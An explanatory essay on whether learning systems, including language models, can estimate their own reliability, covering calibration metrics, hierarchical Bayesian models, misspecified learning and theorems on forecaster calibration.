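# Whether Learning Systems Can Learn How Reliable Their Own Predictions Are

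## What it means for a learner to know how reliable it is

A learning system uses past data to make predictions about new cases. Spam filters, weather models, chatbots and animals all do this, and all make mistakes. The mistakes usually have a pattern. For example, a system that has seen a lot of one kind of material tends to do worse on other kinds. A learner that picked up the pattern could forecast its own accuracy and ask for more evidence before acting where its record is poor. A *reliability model* is whatever a learner uses to make these forecasts, for one case or for a whole subject. It may be a small table of past results or a pattern of activity inside a neural network.

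Psychologists study the human version of this ability under the name metacognition. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), divides it into monitoring, or judging how well one is doing, and control, or using that judgement to plan or shift effort. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes the engineering goal with the examples of a chatbot that displays a confidence score next to each answer and a self-driving car that sounds an alarm in a situation it cannot handle.

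### Three separate achievements

People who say that a system "knows its limits" may mean any of three things. An assistant that answers questions about chemistry and law, for example, might attach a probability to a particular answer. It might also hold a generalisation about a domain, such as "my legal answers are often wrong". And it might act on either of these, by looking up the statute before it answers or passing the question to a lawyer.

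Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, trace this division to the psychologist John Flavell's work in the 1970s and illustrate it with a physics exam. A student feels unsure about one question (Flavell's "metacognitive experience"), comes to think less of their aptitude for physics ("metacognitive knowledge"), and so becomes less likely to choose physics later ("metacognitive control").

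Learners must also learn to generalise from single judgements to their overall reliability. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, asked 29 people to judge which of two boxes held more dots. Each person alternated between two tasks, each easy or hard and with or without feedback, and then chose one to stake a bonus on. People favoured easy tasks over hard ones even without feedback, so they had formed some estimate of their own performance. That estimate was lower without feedback. Accuracy was about 85% on easy tasks and 67% on hard ones, with or without feedback, yet people bet more often on a hard task with feedback than on an easy one without it. They may have just liked betting where they knew their score, but Rouault and colleagues thought a real loss of confidence more likely.

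A language model's decisions about which tasks to accept can improve with little change in its stated confidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict, before trying, whether they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve than to the ones they could not. The models then received a series of job offers that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Their choices were roughly rational given the chances they stated, but those chances were too high. One model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, learned to turn down about half the offers, which was the right proportion. Its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it got no better at telling the jobs it could do from the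 others.

### Measuring confidence against success

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence in words or numbers, or they can infer it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The two measures may disagree. Steyvers and Peters (2025) report in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that the probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence does.

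A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 75% confidence, for example, three quarters should be correct. Expected calibration error is a common measure of how far a model departs from this. To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

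Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half, so it ranges from 0.5 at chance to 1 for perfect separation. A model may discriminate fairly well and still be badly calibrated. In an example from Steyvers and Peters, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

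The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. For each answer, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result; the score is the average over all answers, and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest reporting gives the best expected score. If the true chance of being right is *q* and the learner states *p*, the expected score is

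*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The last term is the cost of misstating the chance, and it disappears only when *p* equals *q*.

Suppose the assistant answers 95 of 100 chemistry questions and 60 of 100 legal questions correctly, and states 77.5% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated overall, because it is right on 155 of 200 questions, or 77.5%, but a user can't tell from its output that it is weaker in law.

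| | Chemistry | Law | All 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Brier score, stating 77.5% throughout | 0.078 | 0.271 | 0.174 |
| Brier score, stating 95% and 60% | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.144 |

The flat figure is wrong by 17.5 percentage points in each subject, and 0.175 squared is 0.031, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.174 and 0.144. Using each subject's actual accuracy instead also raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.75. The assistant still gives every chemistry answer one confidence and every law answer another, so a fairly good AUROC on a mixed test can come entirely from knowing how reliable it is in each subject, without any ability to judge single answers.

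The difference matters when somebody acts on the numbers. Suppose a user lets the assistant answer alone whenever its confidence is at least 70%. With the flat figure, it answers everything and makes 45 mistakes. With an accurate figure for each subject, it answers only the chemistry questions and makes five mistakes. But it also hands over 60 legal questions that it would have got right, and it could identify those only if it had a confidence estimate for each question.

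An assistant can get a good Brier score with little self-knowledge. One that got 95% right in both subjects could state 95% confidence in every answer and score 0.048, much better than the one in the table. Cacioli (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that calibration metrics in general mix how much a model knows with how well its confidence tracks what it knows. Psychologists try to separate the two by dividing the sensitivity of a person's confidence by the sensitivity of their answers. Cacioli had applied that ratio to language models but has since withdrawn the method for open-ended questions, because it requires a choice between two alternatives. Without one, the arithmetic forces the ratio close to 1 whatever the model does.

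### Calibration within groups

The assistant with the flat 77.5% lacks multicalibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration as a standard of fairness. For example, a lender might give every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that figure is the community's true average, the lender is perfectly calibrated for the community but still wrong about the members who would repay. Multicalibration requires calibration within each of a chosen collection of groups. Among the members of a group who receive the probability *v*, the true rate must lie within a small margin of *v*. If law is one of the groups, the assistant's probability differs from the true rate there by 0.175. A second predictor could learn to forecast the assistant's errors from that gap. *When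 does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proved that such a predictor beats a model's own estimate of its error only where multicalibration fails.

A predictor that was accurate for every conceivable subgroup would be perfect, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require accuracy only for groups that a computation of limited size can identify from the available data.

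Real models have weak subjects that an average conceals. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, collected answers and stated confidence from 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions in six subject groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall AUROC of 0.712, but its AUROC was 0.889 on applied and professional subjects and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science. Such profiles are hard to measure reliably, though. When Cacioli split the questions at random into halves, a model's profile on one half typically correlated only 0.16 with its profile on the other. The median number of errors for one model in one subject group was 20, which is little evidence to work from. A learner that tries to find its own weak subjects has the same problem, and it has fewer mistakes to learn from as it performs better.

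A model estimating its own accuracy across subjects can get the overall level wrong, or the differences between subjects. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error by asking 18 models to estimate their accuracy in 20 exam subjects. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimates were 68 percentage points too low on average and GPT-5.5's only 6 points too low, yet their errors about the differences between subjects were almost identical (0.103 and 0.106). *LADDER* also estimated accuracy from simulated users' feedback in sessions of 50 questions. For 14 of the 18 models, applying one average to every subject was more accurate than any of four methods that estimated each subject separately. The average is hard to beat because 50 questions over 20 subjects leave only two or three per subject, but like the flat 77.5%, it doesn't show where the model is weak.

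### Randomness and ignorance

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili will give even odds in both cases, but before the coin lands they can look up only the word. Uncertainty due to randomness is called aleatoric, and uncertainty due to ignorance is called epistemic. A system that must answer immediately can perhaps ignore the distinction. It matters for a system that may decline to answer, wait or look something up, because looking things up doesn't help predict a purely random outcome.

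Textbooks often define ignorance as the part of uncertainty that more data removes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the field's standard way of measuring ignorance. In Young's construction, labels in one region are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label in another. All the training examples come from the first region. Even a million more of them would not reduce the learner's ignorance about the second region, which a single example from that region would remove completely. In a noisy version where a small fraction of the data comes from the second region, the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. Whether more data reduces uncertainty therefore depends on where the data comes from, so a thousand more chemistry questions may not improve the assistant's grasp of law.

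Whether an error counts as reducible also depends on the choice of model. An error that persists because a model is too simple looks irreducible to someone who must keep that type of model, and reducible to someone who can choose a better one. *Position* (2025) describes schools of thought that classify such errors in opposite ways. So "60% right in law" is an incomplete diagnosis of the assistant. Its errors could come from questions that have no settled answer, from too little legal text in training, or from a design that handles legal argument badly, and each calls for a different response.

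### Two meanings of "more evidence"

A learner that requires more evidence in its weak subjects could be giving each observation less weight or collecting more observations before deciding. In the simplest kind of learning, the weight is set by the learning rate, which is the fraction of the gap between the observation and the old estimate that is added to the old estimate to get the new one. When the learning rate is low, no single observation moves the estimate far. Collecting more observations means raising the evidence threshold, which is the degree of support the learner requires before it answers, acts or stops looking. The right threshold depends on how harmful an error would be compared with the burden of making another observation.

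When readings are noisier, it often makes sense for a learner both to give each one less weight and to collect more of them. Averaging *n* independent readings divides the variance of their noise by *n*, so if the variance is four times as large, the learner needs four times as many readings for the same precision.

Suppose an assistant answers 60% of legal questions correctly. If its errors come from poor first guesses, while the statutes it consults are trustworthy and it reads them well, it should consult more statutes and give each one more weight. If its errors come from misreading statutes, it should give each reading less weight. The 60% success rate is consistent with both cases, so a reliability model meant to guide learning has to record which part of the process goes wrong.

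### From unaided to supported

Learners can acquire a reliability model with varying amounts of help. *Explicit support* means any training signal, component or record that someone adds to make a system model its own accuracy.

Ordinary prediction training does not directly teach a model how reliable it is. A language model learns to put probabilities on the next piece of text, usually under a proper scoring rule, which creates some pressure towards honest probabilities. Rudner and Toner call this effect partial, because such training discourages confident mistakes on the training data but does not necessarily produce calibration. The probabilities also describe what text is likely to come next, not how often the model is right about a subject such as law. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) takes the sceptical view that nothing in training selects for accurate self-models.

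In meta-training, developers train one network across many different tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. If some of those tasks have clean data and others noisy data, the network does better by estimating how reliable the data is. Nobody gives it a signal about its own accuracy, though whoever chose the tasks helped it learn this by including both kinds.

Developers can also target accuracy directly by attaching a loss predictor, a model that forecasts the main model's errors, or by rewarding a system for judging itself correctly. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which such a reward consistently brought models' expressed uncertainty closer to their internal uncertainty. In a related approach, *Strangers to Themselves* fine-tunes four models on measurements of their own behaviour.

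The learner with the most support has a stored record of its outcomes. How well it reports its reliability depends on whether it has to tally that record itself. Yin and colleagues gave all 18 of their models statistics on their accuracy in each subject, and every model repeated them without error. They also gave three models a clean list of right and wrong answers and had them calculate their own accuracy. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with actual accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.995, GPT-5.5 scored 0.989 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.835. A short program that tallies the same list scores exactly 1.

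## What ordinary Bayesian learning already provides

A Bayesian learner holds a set of hypotheses and a probability for each. When it receives an observation, it multiplies each probability by how likely the observation is under that hypothesis, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The probabilities before the observation are the *prior*, and the probabilities after it are the *posterior*. The learner can treat "My legal answers are usually wrong" like any other hypothesis, with each marked answer as evidence for or against it. One can therefore argue that a Bayesian learner needs no special mechanism to learn how reliable it is.

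### Learning from a failed prediction

Yudkowsky (2001) made an early version of this argument in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length proposal for designing benevolent AI. He imagines an AI that has a camera, a microphone, a monitor and the goal of producing a loud noise. During a thunderstorm, it detects flashes of light before loud noises and assigns 80% probability to the hypothesis that the flashes cause the noises. If the hypothesis is true, a flash should produce a noise 95% of the time. The AI flashes its monitor, and no noise follows.

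Suppose the hypothesis is true in 80 of 100 possible worlds, and a flash fails to produce a noise in 4 of those 80 and in all 20 of the others. After one failure, 24 worlds remain possible, and the hypothesis is true in 4 of them, so its probability drops to 17%. A second failure lowers it to about 1%. Yudkowsky assigns a noise a value of 100 and a flash a value of −1, so a third attempt isn't worth making. The AI stops trying without anything like pain or frustration, because "the Bayesian Probability Theorem suffices in itself".

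The probability falls this fast because the hypothesis predicted such frequent success. Yudkowsky also considers an AI that is 98% sure that curiosity works about once in a thousand tries. It takes 416 failures in a row to lower that probability to 97%, and 6,086 to lower it to 10%. Such slow updating lets a learner persist with something that rarely works, but it also lets a false hypothesis last a long time if it predicts frequent failure.

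A failure also counts against whatever theory made the hypothesis look likely. Yudkowsky gives no figures for this step, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the AI's 80% comes from uncertainty about how well it guesses causes. It thinks there is a 75% chance that it is a good guesser, right 90% of the time, and a 25% chance that it is a poor one, right half the time. A good guesser would see the flash fail 14.5% of the time and a poor one 52.5% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the AI is a good guesser falls from 75% to 45%. Using only Bayes' rule, the AI has acquired a reliability model, and it should give its next guess about a cause 68% instead of 80%, even if that guess has nothing to do with light or noise.

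Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to the AI's programmers. If one in five of the statements they label 99% certain is wrong, the AI will learn to treat their "99%" as 80%. A learner could correct its own stated confidence in the same way, provided it keeps track of which predictions came from which source. All this is a thought experiment about an AI with explicit hypotheses and numerical probabilities. Language models don't have an explicit list of hypotheses like this, though neural networks can learn to approximate the same inference.

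### A model with two levels

Statisticians apply this reasoning to many domains at once with a hierarchical model. In the version for right and wrong answers, called the beta-binomial model, each domain has its own unknown accuracy, the chance that any one answer in it is right. These accuracies all come from one shared distribution, which describes how much they vary. The learner estimates that distribution from the same answers.

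The shared distribution is a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), whose two parameters act like counts of earlier successes and failures. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *s* right and *f* wrong answers in a domain, the learner's distribution for that domain becomes Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*), so its expected accuracy there is

(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*).

Suppose an assistant expects to be right 80% of the time in a new domain and then gets 3 of its first 10 answers right. If its prior is Beta(8, 2), its new estimate is 11/20, or 55%. Beta(1.6, 0.4) has the same mean but suits a learner whose accuracy varies widely between domains. With that prior, the same record lowers the estimate to 4.6/12, or 38%.

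| | Beta(8, 2) | Beta(1.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy in a new domain | 80% | 80% |
| Standard deviation across domains | 12 points | 23 points |
| Share of domains with accuracy below 50% | 2% | 13% |
| Expected accuracy after one wrong answer | 73% | 53% |
| Expected accuracy after 3 right out of 10 | 55% | 38% |

The sum *a* + *b* determines how fast the estimate moves. After *n* answers, the learning rate is 1/(*a* + *b* + *n* + 1). It starts at 1/11 for Beta(8, 2) and at 1/3 for Beta(1.6, 0.4), and shrinks with each answer.

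The resulting estimate is always a weighted average of a domain's own record and the average over all domains. Under Beta(8, 2), a record of two or three answers, as in the *LADDER* experiments, gets only about a fifth of the weight, and the overall average gets the rest.

### Learning how much domains differ

The assistant can use its records from old domains to learn which of the two priors fits better, so the designer doesn't have to choose. Suppose it begins with even odds on the two priors and has answered ten questions in each of four subjects. If it got 8 right in every subject, the odds become 16 to 1 in favour of Beta(8, 2). If it got 10, 10, 10 and 2 right, its overall accuracy is still 80%, but the odds become 56 to 1 in favour of Beta(1.6, 0.4).

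Now the assistant gets 3 out of 10 in a fifth subject. Averaging over the two priors, weighted by their updated probabilities, gives an expected accuracy of 52% after the even history and 38% after the uneven one. With the uneven history, the assistant has learned that it can be very bad at a subject, so it gives more weight to a poor start.

A full model covers all values of *a* and *b*, not just two pairs. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes such a model for test scores, where it makes estimates more stable for tasks with few questions. The posterior has no exact formula, but a computer can approximate it by drawing samples.

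Learning the spread makes a large difference when evidence about a new domain is scarce. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) uses this kind of model to explain how children learn so much from single examples. In its main illustration, the learner draws marbles from 20 bags and finds that ten bags are all black and ten all white. It then draws one black marble from a new bag. The hierarchical model predicts that about 99% of the marbles in that bag are black. A model with a fixed prior predicts 75%, the same as it would have without the first 20 bags.

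Kemp and colleagues also worked out how best to divide 64 draws between bags of this kind. The model became most confident that bags are uniform with two marbles from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 from each of two bags gave a lot of information about those two but little about bags in general, while drawing one from each of 64 gave none about variation within a bag. An assistant estimating how unevenly its abilities are distributed should likewise try a few questions in many subjects. It would need more than two per subject, though, unless it tends to get everything in a subject right or everything wrong.

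The spread of accuracy across domains also affects the chance of a long run without mistakes. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure, for a given mix of uses. An assistant whose accuracy is exactly 80% in every domain has an 11% chance of answering ten questions in a new domain correctly. If its accuracies follow Beta(8, 2), the chance is 21%, and if they follow Beta(1.6, 0.4), it is 42%, because there are more domains in which the assistant hardly ever fails.

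The choice of prior is often controversial, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a set of priors and report the range of results. An assistant that did this with the two priors above would estimate its accuracy at between 38% and 55% after getting 3 out of 10 right.

### Choosing the domains

This arithmetic assumes that someone has already sorted the questions into domains. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave that to the assessor. They treat broad domains such as law and coding as independent, and share evidence only between subdomains such as coding in Python and coding in C++. A bad record in law therefore doesn't affect their estimate for coding, but would lower the estimate in the model above. Two designers with the same data can reach different conclusions about an assistant's reliability because they divided the questions into domains differently.

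Domains can also overlap. *DEPART* (2026) analyses language models' accuracy on many tests, each given in every language studied. Its hierarchical model divides the differences in accuracy between languages into a part due to the language itself, a part specific to each pairing of language and language model, and a part specific to each pairing of language and test. A learner that applied the same approach to itself could distinguish a general weakness in Swahili from a weakness in legal questions asked in Swahili.

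A learner can discover some of the structure for itself. Kemp and colleagues extended their model to group categories into broader kinds without being given the number of kinds. From two examples of each of four categories, it separated solid objects, which tend to share a shape, from substances, which tend to share a material. But the researchers had specified which examples belonged to the same category and which features to compare.

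An experiment with toddlers suggests that this information matters. Children who heard a name for each group of same-shaped objects learned to expect things with the same name to have the same shape, and applied this to new names, but children who saw the same objects without names did not. The model predicts that names make no difference if the children know which objects belong together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the second group may not have known this, though they accept that the model may be missing something about language.

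### Error patterns outside the hypotheses

More data will not correct a bad choice of domains. Suppose an assistant answers 80% of questions about long-standing statutes correctly, but only 20% of questions about recently amended ones. If two thirds of its legal questions concern long-standing statutes, its accuracy in law is 60%. If its model has no domain narrower than "law", its estimate will converge to 60%, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points after 1,000 questions. That estimate is still 20 points too low for long-standing statutes and 40 points too high for recently amended ones.

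Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain why this happens. Updating only moves probability between hypotheses that the prior already includes. If none of them is true, the posterior concentrates on whichever comes closest to the data. After *n* observations, the posterior for a hypothesis *θ* is approximately proportional to

prior(*θ*) × exp(−*n*(*d*(*θ*) − *d*\*)),

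where *d*(*θ*) measures how badly *θ* fits, per observation, and *d*\* is the misfit of the best hypothesis available. As *n* grows, every hypothesis that fits worse than the best one loses its probability exponentially fast. Only the difference between *d*(*θ*) and *d*\* enters the formula, so the best hypothesis wins just as decisively when it is a poor one. The learner even remains certain that it will converge on the truth, a form of self-trust that has its own theorems.

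An obvious repair is to add a hypothesis that means "none of the above". But to update it, the learner must know how probable each observation would be if all its other hypotheses were false, and it usually can't work that out. Gelman and Shalizi add that even with those probabilities, the extra hypothesis could substantially change the learner's other conclusions.

They recommend checking the model from outside, by simulating data from it and comparing the simulated data with the real data. In their work on American elections, they first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that this model fitted badly, so they let the effect vary by state and found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. Gelman's *Comment*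 (2007) supports similar checks on the upper level of a hierarchical model, including one that simulates new groups. A graph of the assistant's accuracy against the date of each statute would expose the problem, but somebody would have to think of plotting the date.

Ordinary Bayesian updating can detect a failing model in some simple settings. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a drone that predicts where a person will walk. Its model gives each possible step a probability proportional to exp(*βQ*), where *Q* measures how well the step serves the person's presumed goal. A large *β* makes the best step almost certain, and a *β* of zero makes all steps equally likely. The drone updates a probability distribution over *β* after every step. If the person swerves unexpectedly, low values of *β* gain probability,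 the predictions spread out, and the drone keeps its distance.

Fisac and colleagues tested this in simulation on 48 recorded walks by 16 people. When people walked around a coffee spill that wasn't in the drone's model, the adaptive drone generally stayed further from them than drones with a fixed high or low *β*, and reached its destination sooner. When people went straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well.

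Here *β* = 0 works as a "none of the above" hypothesis because a walking person has a limited range of possible steps, which are easy to treat as equally likely. Answers to legal questions have no such simple baseline. The drone also learns from this method only that its predictions are failing, and nothing about the coffee.

The prior matters too. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) calculates how soon, at best, a robot of this kind could become 90% sure that its model doesn't explain a person's behaviour, and shows that an optimistic prior makes this harder. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies the same idea to robots that learn from people's corrections. If none of the robot's hypotheses can explain a correction, the robot ignores it and falls back on its prior. This prevents the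 robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the robot may also discard evidence that its hypotheses are incomplete.

### Misplaced blame and missing outcomes

A learner may also see its failures and blame them on something else. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) analyses a model by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack in which an agent's results depend on its own ability and an unobserved outside factor. The agent overestimates its ability and never revises that estimate. It does revise its estimate of the outside factor by Bayes' rule, so each disappointing result makes it more pessimistic about that factor. If such an agent plans ahead, it ends up making less effort the more overconfident it is. Similarly, an assistant whose designer fixed too high a value for its reading skill would learn to distrust the statute database.

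*How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020) calls this kind of learning self-defeating, because the agent's belief about the outside factor becomes less accurate and leads it to worse actions. In the same theory, an agent that underrates its own ability also misjudges the outside factor, but the size of its error about itself limits how large that mistake can be.

Comparing rival models doesn't always correct a learner's false model. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that switches to a competing model whenever the competitor fits the data sufficiently better. The agent can keep a false model, even when the competitor is true, if the false model leads it to actions whose results match that model's predictions exactly. In Ba's version of the ability problem, overconfidence is more likely to persist than underconfidence, because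 an overconfident agent's beliefs about the outside factor reinforce themselves.

Pessimism can also survive because it keeps a learner from gathering evidence against it. In another of Ba's examples, investors who are extremely pessimistic about the stock market stay out of it and never see the returns that would correct them, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn the truth. Similarly, if an assistant declined all legal questions after a bad start, its estimate of its own reliability on them would stay low even if an update had since fixed the problem.

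The outcomes a learner does see may provide less evidence than they appear to. The beta-binomial model counts every answer as independent evidence, which is reasonable when each task starts in a fresh session, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume. In a long task where one early mistake causes nine more, a learner that counts ten failures will revise its estimate too far.

Feedback is often selective as well. Suppose an assistant gives 100 legal answers, 40 of them wrong, and users complain about 10 of the wrong ones. If the assistant counts every answer without a complaint as correct, it will estimate its accuracy at 90%, and more feedback of the same kind will make it more confident in that estimate. But 10 complaints fit both 90% accuracy with every error reported and 60% accuracy with a quarter of errors reported equally well. To tell these two cases apart, the assistant would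 need something like a lawyer's review of a random sample of its answers.

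## Whether a reasoner can vouch for its own accuracy

Even a learner that sees the outcome of every prediction has to use its own judgement to assess that judgement. Mathematicians have proved that such self-assessment has limits and have found partial ways around them.

### A forecaster who cannot doubt the final number

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) studies a weather forecaster who states a probability of rain for tomorrow, sees whether it rains, and then makes the next forecast. The forecaster is *coherent*, meaning that the forecasts obey the laws of probability and follow from one prior by Bayes' rule. To test the forecaster, one can pick any set of days, such as those with a forecast near 30% or those that follow a rainy day, as long as the choice of each day uses only information from before that day. The test compares the average forecast on those days with the frequency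 of rain. Dawid proved that if the set is infinite, the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the claim that the gap between the two will shrink to zero.

The proof uses the fact that each forecast is the forecaster's own expectation. The error on any day is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error is zero given everything that happened before, so the errors should average out in the long run, like the wins and losses of a gambler who plays only fair games.

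However bad the record gets, the forecaster must still, in Dawid's words, "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated". Suppose that each day the forecaster also names a temperature that it thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to fall above or below. Over 100 days, the maximum is above the named temperature 80 times. Beforehand, the forecaster put the chance of such a lopsided result at less than one in a billion. It must still give even odds for the next day, because it has already used the whole record to choose the new temperature.

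This is consistent with the example of Yudkowsky's AI, which used Bayes' rule to learn that it might be a poor guesser. After one failure, it became less confident in its next guess. Its lower confidence already accounts for its doubts about its guessing, and the AI is certain that its final probabilities will match how often it is right. A Bayesian can doubt any part of itself that its hypotheses describe, but not the accuracy of the final probabilities it calculates.

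The theorem does require feedback. Without it, according to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if it regards them as independent. Yudkowsky's AI would not regard its guesses as independent. If it made a thousand guesses before seeing any results, it would give each one an 80% chance of being right but expect a success rate near either 90% or 50%, depending on whether it was a good guesser.

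Dawid showed that a forecaster is incoherent if it adjusts its own forecasts to correct for a bad record. For example, if it rained on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, the forecaster might lower its next 30% forecast to 20%. But it already knew the record when it arrived at 30%, so it would be giving one event two different probabilities based on the same information.

Dawid found this result troubling. Many Bayesians accept Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to anything that could happen. Miscalibration often happens, but a coherent forecaster must give their own miscalibration probability zero. He concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as a hospital would treat a diagnostic program, using them while they seem to work and changing them when they don't match the results. He admitted that this isn't guaranteed to work better than staying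 coherent.

In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane defended coherence. To have a complete prior, a forecaster would need to anticipate every possible future observation, including new meteorological theories, and decide in advance how to respond to each. Nobody can do this, but anyone who had would already have planned for a run of bad forecasts and would have no reason to depart from the plan when one came. If Kadane is right, recalibration makes sense as a repair to a badly specified prior, and probably every prior in use is badly specified.

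The forecaster's confidence is justified if its prior includes the true process. But a forecaster with the wrong hypotheses can still pass a weak test. Suppose it rains on 80% of days that follow a rainy day and 20% of days that follow a dry one. A forecaster that treats days as independent will settle on a forecast of 50%, and it will rain on half of all days. The mistake shows up only if somebody checks the days after rain separately.

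### Weather that defeats any fixed method

Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent prior would be calibrated whatever the weather did. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985), a one-page note, showed that no such prior exists. Oakes lets the chance of rain depend on the forecast *x*, so that it is *x* + ½ when *x* is at most ½ and 1 − *x* when *x* is higher. After a forecast of 30%, the chance of rain is 80%, and after a forecast of 70% it is 30%. The chance never equals the forecast, so on the days with any given forecast, the frequency of rain converges to a number other than the forecast.

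An even simpler rule is that it rains if the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace this rule to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. An opponent who controlled the weather could use it against any deterministic method, which computes each forecast from past data by a fixed procedure.

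The beta-binomial learner from the previous section is such a method. If it starts with the flat prior Beta(1, 1), its forecast after *r* rainy days out of *n* is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Putnam's rule then produces this record:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% | 33% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| Rain | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The weather alternates between dry and rainy days, but the learner can't detect this because all its hypotheses assume a constant chance of rain. It always rains after a forecast below 50% and never after a forecast of exactly 50%. But the lower forecasts gradually approach 50%, so from day 9, someone who rounded the forecasts to the nearest 10% would record 50% every day and find the learner perfectly calibrated. A learner that also considered alternating weather would soon predict this sequence, but the opponent's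 rule would then produce a different one.

Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), shows that such sequences are typical. He imagines two players who take turns adding a stretch of days to an endless weather record. The first wants the forecaster to be calibrated, and the second wants to prevent it. On each of her turns, the second player adds days by Putnam's rule until the average error is at least 25 percentage points, either on the days with forecasts below 50% or on the rest. She can do this whatever the first player has added, so the forecaster never settles into calibration.

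In one game that topologists use, two players take turns forever, each adding a finite run of outcomes to a record. A set of sequences counts as rare if the second player can always keep the record out of it. The sequences on which any given forecaster is calibrated are rare in this sense, yet a Bayesian forecaster gives a total probability of 1 to the sequences on which it is calibrated. Belot accepts that this causes no special trouble for practical statisticians. "Rare" here means rare among all possible sequences, and real weather doesn't respond to forecasts. He argues against the view that rationality requires people to be certain that they are calibrated.

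Some forecasts do change the outcomes they predict, though. Suppose an AI legal assistant states the probability that a final document will contain a serious error. A lawyer reviews the draft and removes any errors if the probability is 50% or more, and otherwise the draft goes out unread. Documents given a high probability of error will then contain almost no errors, and the remaining errors will be in documents given a low probability. The assistant could avoid this by predicting whether the original draft contains an error, since the lawyer's review doesn't affect that.

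### Randomised forecasts

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster can stay calibrated by randomising its forecasts, even when an opponent chooses the weather. For example, it could toss a coin each day to choose between forecasts of 49% and 51%. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and all its past forecasts, but must fix the weather before seeing how the coin lands. If the forecaster chooses the probability of each forecast well each day, its calibration error approaches zero whatever the opponent does.

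Foster and Vohra's later review, *Calibration* (2011), gives a short proof from game theory. It defines miscalibration as the squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast, averaged over all days. Suppose the opponent has to reveal her strategy, including the odds of any random choices she makes. The forecaster can then calculate the actual chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to one of a fixed list of values. Over a long enough period, this keeps miscalibration as low as the rounding allows. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, then implies that a single randomised strategy does just as well against any strategy the opponent chooses, even if she reveals nothing in advance.

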